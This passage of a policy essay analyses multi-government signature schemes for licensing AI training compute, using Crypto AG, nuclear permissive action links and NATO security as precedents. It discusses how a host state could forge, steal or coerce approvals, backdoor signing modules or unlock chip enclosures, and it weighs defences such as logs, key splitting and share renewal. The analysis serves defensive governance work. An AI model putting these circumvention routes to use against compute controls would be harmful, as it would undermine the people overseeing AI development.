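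Allies were among the targets. The CIA and the BND agreed to protect only the United States, West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. Italy and Greece, both members of NATO, used machines whose messages the two services could read. South Korea, which is on MacAskill's list of founding members, was buying the machines in the 1980s. The Netherlands, also on the list, worked with the NSA on similar machines that went to Turkey, another NATO ally, without the BND's knowledge.

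Even the partners could not rely on each other. West Germany, and later reunified Germany, took part in the operation until 1993. It withdrew partly because spying on Italy and Greece fit poorly with its hopes for a common European foreign policy. The CIA promised that the Germans could keep reading the machines' messages. Dobson reports that the CIA kept this promise, according to its own records, but BND sources maintain that the Americans changed the machines so that the Germans could no longer read the messages.

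Most of what historians know comes from a 96-page CIA history and the recollections of German officers. Both are self-congratulatory, but the Germans wrote theirs partly to correct the Americans, and the two accounts agree on the essentials. Several officials, including former NSA director Bobby Ray Inman, have since confirmed those essentials.

A host that wanted to weaken its allies' signing equipment could use the same approach. A signing key is secure only if nobody can guess it. If a module secretly chose its keys from a limited range, it would look normal to its owner, but the host could work out the key. This would be a common-cause compromise by the government that the keys are supposed to restrain. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, one of them a method for generating random numbers.

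Buying from several makers protects against this only if the host doesn't influence them all. American and German intelligence placed undercover officers in or near some of Crypto AG's competitors to influence their managers. When that didn't work at the Swiss company Gretag, they ran smear campaigns against its products. The NSA also let NATO countries make American and British cipher machines without paying for the designs, partly so that no European company would find it worth developing its own. An offer from the host to equip every keyholder for free would therefore deserve some suspicion, even though the weakest allies would have good reason to accept.

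Customers were slow to act on the warnings they received. An American journalist's book on the NSA exposed the arrangement in the early 1980s. In 1986 President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages to justify an air strike, which should have alerted other users of the machines, but sales continued. Argentina complained repeatedly about weak ciphers, and Crypto AG sent engineers with repairs that the NSA and the BND had approved. An engineer who actually fixed Syria's machines lost his job in 1977. Argentina, Italy and several other countries had cancelled or suspended their contracts by 1996, but only after Iran arrested a salesman and he told his story to the press.

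A government's ministers may also not know that its equipment is compromised. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known of the CIA's role since 1993 and benefited from it, according to Swissinfo. The service had not told the responsible minister. A keyholder's spies could similarly discover a weakness in the signing modules and decide it was more useful to exploit than to report.

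Reading allies' messages would help a faction even if the allies' signing keys were secure. During the Camp David talks in 1978, American codebreakers read Egypt's communications with other Arab states, which helped President Carter see where he could win concessions. A president who could read allied cables about a training run could learn how each government meant to vote.

### Whether the host needs signatures at all

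A sceptic could argue that it hardly matters whether somebody can forge an approval if the host country can remove the locks on the chips. The host has the chips, so its engineers can take them apart and its police can keep foreign inspectors out. On this view, a leader who is ready to overthrow the constitution will not be deterred because the Dutch government has not signed an approval.

Whether the host can remove the locks depends on the enclosure and on whether the leader cares about being found out. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want to avoid detection, from overt ones, who don't mind it. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough to deter a covert adversary. Against an overt one, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before anyone can get past the lock. The sceptic is largely right about a system that relies on firmware alone, which would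 be weaker than either kind of enclosure, and about the first few years, when the host would also have plenty of older chips with no lock.

Good enclosures make it hard to free chips in large numbers. Suppose a skilled team needs a day to open one enclosure without triggering the circuit that disables the chip. Freeing 100,000 chips would then take a hundred teams a thousand days. Everyone on those teams would know they were freeing chips, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. A software flaw that unlocked every chip at once would remove these obstacles, and Aarne and Petrie find such a flaw difficult to rule out.

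Sabotaging the chips in the factory has a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors should thoroughly test about one finished device in a thousand. The chance of testing at least one of *n* sabotaged chips is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 chips and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The inspectors would still have to recognise the sabotage. But a faction that has captured enough keys can leave every chip as designed, so even a perfect test would find nothing.

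A valid approval also delays any response, because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. If the host began opening enclosures, the allies could respond before it finished, for example by cutting off supplies of chipmaking equipment or warning the host's own courts and legislature. But they would not respond to what they believed was an approved run until somebody used the model.

Aarne and Petrie's model of why a state might break an international agreement gives a rough idea of what that time is worth. In the model, two powers are deciding whether to keep to an agreement on AI, and the value of keeping to it is set at 1. Losing the race that follows a breach, or suffering a catastrophe, is worth 0. Breaking the agreement first pays if

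value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state needs about a 74% chance of winning to gain from breaking the agreement. Its chance of winning improves the longer the breach goes unnoticed. The model concerns rival powers, so it fits a host and its allies only loosely. A would-be dictator may also have more to gain than a state does. If winning were worth five times as much to the leader as leaving office on schedule, the leader would need only a 22% chance at the same risk of catastrophe.

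Forging an approval carries a risk that opening the chips doesn't, because an ally that sees a complete list of accepted approvals may find one it never gave. A faction would therefore probably prefer to get allies to sign willingly by describing the run falsely, and use a captured key only if it still had too few signatures. Better enclosures would make seeking signatures more attractive, because the chips would be harder to open.

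## Defences and what they cost

Measures that make a signature harder to steal often slow down legitimate signing, so a defence against wrongful authorisation can raise the risk of a wrongful block. Most also require keyholders to trust someone new, such as an inspector or an equipment maker. The United States faced a similar choice around 1960, when it was stationing nuclear weapons with allies whose security it doubted.

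### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for the US Congress, visited 15 nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. US law required the country to keep possession of its weapons. Chet Holifield, who chaired the group, later told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the Americans had "just a token custody" and that the allies controlled the weapons for all practical purposes. He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized the weapons.

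According to Gizmodo, Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found American bombs on West German aircraft during the trip and advised a US guard to shoot at the weapons if he feared somebody was about to misuse them. Agnew also suggested a better safeguard, an electronic lock whose master control the Americans would keep.

The committee had reported to the president by February 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* dates a presidential memorandum on protecting the weapons from unauthorised use to 6 April. Engineers developed Agnew's idea into the permissive action link, and on 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered it for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had priced five options. Locks for the missiles in Turkey and Italy and for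 bombs on allied alert aircraft would cost $2.9 million. Covering every weapon meant for allied forces would cost $10.2 million, and adding those meant for American forces would bring the total to $23.4 million. Kennedy chose the $23.4 million option, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964.

The weapon would not work until someone entered a preset number. Either a headquarters or, if circumstances required, the American officer at the base could hold the number. An Italian or West German unit kept its missile or aircraft but could no longer arm the warhead without the Americans. This took control away from the weaker custodian without making it more careful.

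With AI compute, the same remedy would move the allies' keys to whichever country guarded them best. That might well be the host, and the scheme exists to prevent the host from holding all the keys. The keyholders therefore need to defend each key where it is, which is a harder problem than the one Agnew solved.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that the locks might also leave American troops unable to use their own weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. Holifield recalled a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. He wanted locks where allies could reach the weapons, but thought fitting them on American ships went too far.

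The US government was also slow to fit the locks. It had sold its allies missiles and aircraft designed to carry nuclear warheads and felt obliged to supply the warheads. According to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), it stopped sending warheads in January 1961 while it studied custody, with about 500 already in Europe for allied forces. In spring 1962 it decided to send about 1,000 more before any locks were ready. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks top priority, but in 1974 the defence secretary found that some tactical weapons still had none. An alliance that handed out compute keys before agreeing on security standards could easily end up in the same position.

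Custodians can also defeat a lock they dislike. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the US Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that no one would be without it in a crisis. The Air Force told Congress it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a missile.

### Common standards and inspection

NATO's rules for classified material are the obvious model for keyholders. Each member's national security authority vets people and protects the alliance's secrets in that country. NATO sets minimum standards, and its Office of Security inspects how members apply them. Keyholders could adopt a similar system and refuse to add a government's key to the chips until its signing office passes an inspection.

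Good security reduces both failures by making it harder to forge a signature or hide a request. There is some evidence that inspection works. Holifield said in 1962 that a recent visit had found great improvement in the security of nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because the United States was choosing and training its custodians more carefully. The improvement came before the locks were in place.

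But NATO depends on each government to run its own system honestly. Herman Simm, who ran the Estonian department that protected NATO's secrets, was a Russian spy. An inspector can check that a safe is locked and that two people have signed the register, but neither check would have revealed that Walker was photographing the key lists.

Inspectors are also a risk, because a team that visits all nine signing offices learns the weaknesses of all nine. If the host employs the team, the host learns them as well. Inspectors from several countries who each see only a few offices would know less, but they would also be less likely to notice that one ally was far behind the rest. NATO could not simply run the inspections, because four of the nine countries on MacAskill's list are not members.

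Keyholders would find a single standard easier to accept than separate rules for each country, since no government likes to hear that it needs special supervision, but they would probably be tempted to set that standard at a level the weakest of them could meet. The White House and Congress argued over uniform rules in 1962. The government had decided not to give certain powerful weapons to allied alert aircraft, and then removed them from American alert aircraft as well, to treat everyone alike. Holifield objected that the law required a separate judgement about each country.

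Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should be designed to reveal tampering, the approach nuclear inspectors take, because no device can resist every attack. This works well for signing modules, since a thief usually wants the theft to stay secret, but less well for the host's chips, since a leader who is about to seize power may not mind discovery.

### Dividing a key within one country

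A government could split its key among three institutions, such as an intelligence agency, an AI regulator and a court, and require any two of them to sign. With a threshold signature, the chips would still receive a single national signature. An attacker would need two of the institutions to either forge or withhold that signature, so splitting the key makes both less likely.

If an attacker has compromised each institution with an independent probability *p*, then:

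chance of controlling the national key = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

When *p* is 2%, the risk falls to 0.12%, about a seventeenth of the original. When *p* is 20%, it falls to 10.4%, roughly half. The weakest ally therefore gets the smallest proportional reduction, although its risk falls by more percentage points. If its *p* were 50%, its risk would not fall at all.

If all nine keyholders in the earlier example divided their keys this way, the chance of a wrongful block would fall from one in 11,000 to about one in 100 million with a threshold of six. If all nine had to sign, it would fall only from 32% to 11%, and nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the careless ally.

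The institutions may not be independent, though. They might use the same vetting service, answer to the same ministry or buy computers from the same supplier. The next table shows what happens when a single failure can expose all three.

| Risk for each institution | All of it independent | One-tenth of it shared | Half of it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% | 0.30% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 10.7% | 13.1% |

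A small government's institutions are likely to have more in common, and the government would also have to find three sets of trained custodians. If it struggled to staff one signing office, it might borrow people from the host for the other two.

Dividing control among three institutions gives little protection against coercion, because a frightened cabinet can give all three the same order. Aarne and Petrie foresee this problem in ruleset agreements, where a country with several votes could give them to independent representatives but would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. Including one court that ministers can't instruct would not be enough, because the cabinet could still get the signature or refusal it wants from the other two institutions. At least two of the three would have to be willing to defy the cabinet.

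### Making old thefts expire

Governments that hold shares of one secret can replace the shares without changing the secret. For example, the secret 7 can be stored as the value of the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 0, so that any two governments can recover it. The first three shares are 10, 13 and 16. To renew them, the governments add a line that passes through zero, such as 2*x*, which gives 12, 17 and 22. Any two new shares still recover 7, but a thief who combines the first old share, 10, with the second new one, 17, gets 3.

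In practice, each holder contributes a random line, so nobody knows the total. The arithmetic also uses very large numbers. With renewal, an attacker has to steal enough shares between one renewal and the next. In the earlier example, a thief with a 1% chance a year of stealing each of nine shares had a one in 540 chance of collecting six within twenty years. If the holders renewed the shares every year, the chance over the same period would be about one in 600 million.

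Each government has to trust the others to destroy their old shares, because anyone who holds six from the same year can still recover the secret. Renewal also adds ways for a lockout to happen, since a government that misses a renewal or saves the wrong file has a share that no longer works with the others. If four of the nine governments did so, the remaining five could not recover the secret. Annual renewal seems a reasonable compromise for a locked model, and a rehearsal after each renewal would show whether the new shares work.

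### Suspending a keyholder

If a government discovers a spy in its signing office, it should be able to make the chips stop accepting its key without waiting for a vote. An attacker who captured that power could remove only that one key.

The other governments may also want to suspend a key, for example because they suspect a minister of helping a rival. This power is more dangerous. Suppose six of nine governments must sign and the host has only five signatures. It could get a sceptical ally suspended and then argue that five of the remaining eight should be enough. To prevent this, the threshold should stay at six whenever a key is out of use. But then, with each suspension, an attacker needs to capture one fewer key to cause a wrongful block. After four suspensions, the attacker doesn't need to capture any, because the five remaining governments can't produce six signatures.

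If any two governments could suspend another, an attacker with two keys could suspend four others and stop every approval. Requiring four governments to order a suspension would prevent an attacker with two keys from doing this. A replacement key should need at least as many signatures as a training run, since an attacker might offer its own key as the replacement.

Requiring unanimity would make suspension nearly useless. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other governments agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. The European Parliament began the procedure against Hungary in 2018, and Hungary still had its vote when Fidesz lost power in 2026.

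A suspension also has to reach the chips, and their owner can block it. Each licence could require an up-to-date list of signers, just as it requires a minimum ruleset version. With monthly licences, a suspended key would then work for at most another month, which is still long enough to approve an illegitimate run.

### Delays, logs and displays

A waiting period would give governments time to notice a forgery. Petrie and Aarne already want guarantee processors to have accurate clocks, so the chips could delay acting on an approval until it had spent two weeks in a log that all the keyholders could read. Any government that saw a signature it had not given could cancel the approval.

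Web browsers use a similar remedy for false certificates like DigiNotar's. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that aren't recorded in a public log, so website owners can check for certificates they never requested.

Suppose the host's leader has stolen five allied signatures, and each of those allies has a 90% chance of checking the log in time. The chance that all five miss the forgery is one in 100,000. A log protects much less against deception, because a government that believed a false description will see a signature it meant to give. That government still has two more weeks in which somebody might expose the lie.

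Governments would have to trust the log's operators. The host could not run it alone, since it might show the chips one version and the allies another. If three organisations in different countries kept copies and the chips required confirmation from two of them, a single dishonest operator could not hide or delay an approval.

During a two-week delay, the time horizons of rivals' models would grow by around 9%, since two weeks is about an eighth of the doubling time METR finds. A developer could avoid most of the loss by applying while it was still preparing the data centre. Urgent security fixes are harder to plan for, and if the rules exempted them from the delay, an attacker would try to disguise a harmful ruleset as a fix.

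Publishing the log would help journalists and courts in the host country notice an unexpected approval. It would also show a blackmailer whether a government had obeyed, a problem that Schelling's secret ballot avoids. Letting only keyholders read the log would partly solve this, but a foreign service with a spy in any of the nine governments could probably still read it.

Officials also need to see what they are signing. The Bybit theft succeeded because all the signers relied on one altered page. Each office could check a request on two devices from different makers. Each device would separately translate the request into plain language and show in large type any change to who must sign or how many signatures are needed. If each device has an independent 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that both are is one in 10,000, but it could still be 1% if one company wrote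 the software for both. An attacker who controls either device can delay a signature by making the two disagree, and neither device can show why the host wants the model.

### Equipment from different makers

If one supplier equips all nine signing offices and there is a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every key, the chance of either failure is about 1%. Suppose instead that three suppliers each equip three governments, and each supplier independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes its three keys. An attacker who needs six keys could then get them through flaws at two suppliers, and the chance of a wrongful authorisation falls to about 0.03%.

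The chance of a wrongful block falls much less, to about 0.7%. A flaw at one supplier gives the attacker three of the four keys needed to block, so the attacker needs only one more from the other six governments, which may include the careless ally. Using three suppliers therefore protects well against forged approvals but rather poorly against sabotage. More suppliers would help, if enough competent ones existed and did not all use the same components.

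Aarne and Petrie apply the idea to AI chips. They suggest giving each device two guarantee processors that follow the same specification, one from each of two rival blocs. All data passes through both processors, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor is then useless by itself, and a country outside both blocs can trust the device as long as the blocs do not conspire. Aarne and Petrie think a rise in the cost of security from 5% to 10% would be tolerable. But the design also makes it easier to block the device, because either bloc could hide a flaw that makes its processor disagree with the other on command.

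They also suggest distributing finished devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct a bad batch to a chosen buyer. This is cheap and could work for signing modules. A host that wanted to weaken the Dutch module, as the CIA and the BND weakened Crypto AG's machines, would have to weaken the whole batch and risk receiving some of them itself. The keyholders could also have somebody other than the manufacturer test every module.

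### Duress signals and joint retaliation

Burglar alarms often accept a duress code, which appears to switch the alarm off but calls the police. A signing device could accept one too. Each signature would carry a reference number that looks random to outsiders, but the other keyholders could use it to check whether the custodian had entered the normal code or the duress code. During the waiting period, they could discard any signature made with the duress code.

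A duress warning might protect a custodian whose family is in danger. It would do little when a cabinet has decided to give in, because ministers who want the threat to end have no reason to warn anyone. It also gives a captured government an excuse to disown a valid signature, which could block a legitimate run. The warnings are worthless if the host can read them and is also the one making the threats.

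Allies can defend against coercion of a whole government by promising to retaliate together. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it respond to economic pressure on a member by imposing tariffs, limiting investment or excluding bidders from public contracts. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, while China was restricting trade with Lithuania. Using it requires only a qualified majority of governments, rather than the unanimity needed to renew EU sanctions, so one captured member can't block it.

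Joint retaliation increases what an attacker stands to lose, so a threat needs a better chance of success to be worth making. If the prize is worth four times the original loss and retaliation doubles that loss, the required chance of success rises from 20% to 33%. If the prize is worth twenty times the original loss, the required chance rises only from about 5% to 9%. Retaliation would therefore deter threats in a dispute over wine better than threats meant to stop a rival from building the most powerful AI in the world.

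The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have eight weeks to decide whether it counts as coercion. Negotiations come before any retaliation, so a rival could gain a six-month delay before the EU imposed any tariffs. Only two of MacAskill's nine members, Germany and the Netherlands, belong to the EU, so the others would need a treaty of their own.

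That treaty could include compensation for companies that lose business, which would make it easier for a government to refuse a demand. But each member would have to trust the others to pay, even though the others' exporters might be profiting from the dispute. Members would be least likely to keep the promise in a dispute with the host, whose economy is larger than all of theirs combined. During the dispute over Greenland, Emmanuel Macron wanted to use the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, but President Trump dropped his tariff threat before the EU started the procedure.

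### Starting, continuing and stopping

The keyholders can limit the damage from a captured key by setting different thresholds for different decisions. Aarne and Petrie's hardware would allow this, since each kind of update could require approval from different parties or depend on other conditions. A chip can easily count signatures, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be much harder to enforce limits on what future rules may say, such as a ban on favouring one country, because nobody knows how to define favouritism precisely enough.

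Starting a large training run should require many signatures, because a finished model may be impossible to recall. Renewing the licence for all the chips could require fewer, because a lapse would hurt every user. If there are nine keys, and starting takes six signatures while renewal takes four, an attacker needs four keys to block a new run but six to make the licence lapse. The drawback is that the host needs only three allies to keep the chips running after the others have lost confidence in it. Majority extensions and baseline rulesets have much the same drawback.

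A short pause could give the doubtful allies back some of that power. Any two governments might be allowed to stop a run for three days, while a longer stop would require five governments. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 3.8% chance of controlling at least two of the nine keys, so the expected loss from an abusive pause would be under three hours. Each government would need its own limit, perhaps one pause a quarter, because an accomplice of the host could use up a single shared pause a week before the illegitimate run began.

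A three-day pause is long enough to check whether a signature was genuine, but probably too short to investigate a secret loyalty. The chips' owner could hide an order to pause, so the chips would have to continue only after receiving confirmation that nobody had given one. Whoever sends these confirmations can stop the run by withholding them, so this job too needs more than one organisation.

### Dropping the least secure ally

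Removing the careless ally appears to be the simplest defence. In the example, this would leave eight governments, each with a 2% chance of compromise. The effect depends on the threshold used afterwards. In the last column, each ally has a 34% chance of yielding to the host, as in the earlier calculation.

| Arrangement | Foreign rival blocks a run | Host steals the allied signatures it needs | Host gets them by threats |
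|---|---|---|---|
| Nine keyholders, six must sign | 0.009% | 1 in 900,000 | 9% |
| Eight keyholders, six must sign | 0.04% | 1 in 15 million | 5% |
| Eight keyholders, five must sign | 0.001% | 1 in 190,000 | 18% |

If the threshold stays at six, dropping the careless ally makes a wrongful block more than four times as likely. A rival then needs three keys to block instead of four, which outweighs the loss of its easiest target. If the threshold falls to five, blocking becomes harder, but the host's chance of forcing approval doubles. Bringing the careless ally up to the others' standard would cut the chance of a block to 0.002% without helping the host.

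Removing a keyholder is still right in some cases. Better equipment won't stop a government from passing secrets to an adversary. If all the keyholders must sign, removing the careless ally also roughly halves the chance of a wrongful block.

Knowing whom to remove is harder. In 1962 Holifield expected France to fall into political chaos once Charles de Gaulle was gone, possibly under leaders who sympathised with the communists. He opposed giving France advanced submarine secrets, partly because he thought its security was too weak. De Gaulle resigned in 1969, and within two months French voters elected his former prime minister. The committee had much more confidence in Britain, but in the same month as the hearing, British police arrested John Vassall, an Admiralty clerk who had passed naval secrets to the Soviet Union since the 1950s.

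The host's assessment of its allies is especially suspect. An ally that shares little intelligence with the host might do badly in inspections based on American procedures, but its signature might also be the hardest for the host to steal or predict. Removing that ally would make the remaining offices look more secure while leaving the group more dependent on the host. The table would understate this loss because it treats the allies' decisions as independent.

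A government could also give up its key but keep the right to read the log and question the developers. It would then have no key for an attacker to steal, and it could still warn the others about a suspicious run. However, they could ignore the warning, and a coup leader who already had enough signatures would not need to answer it.
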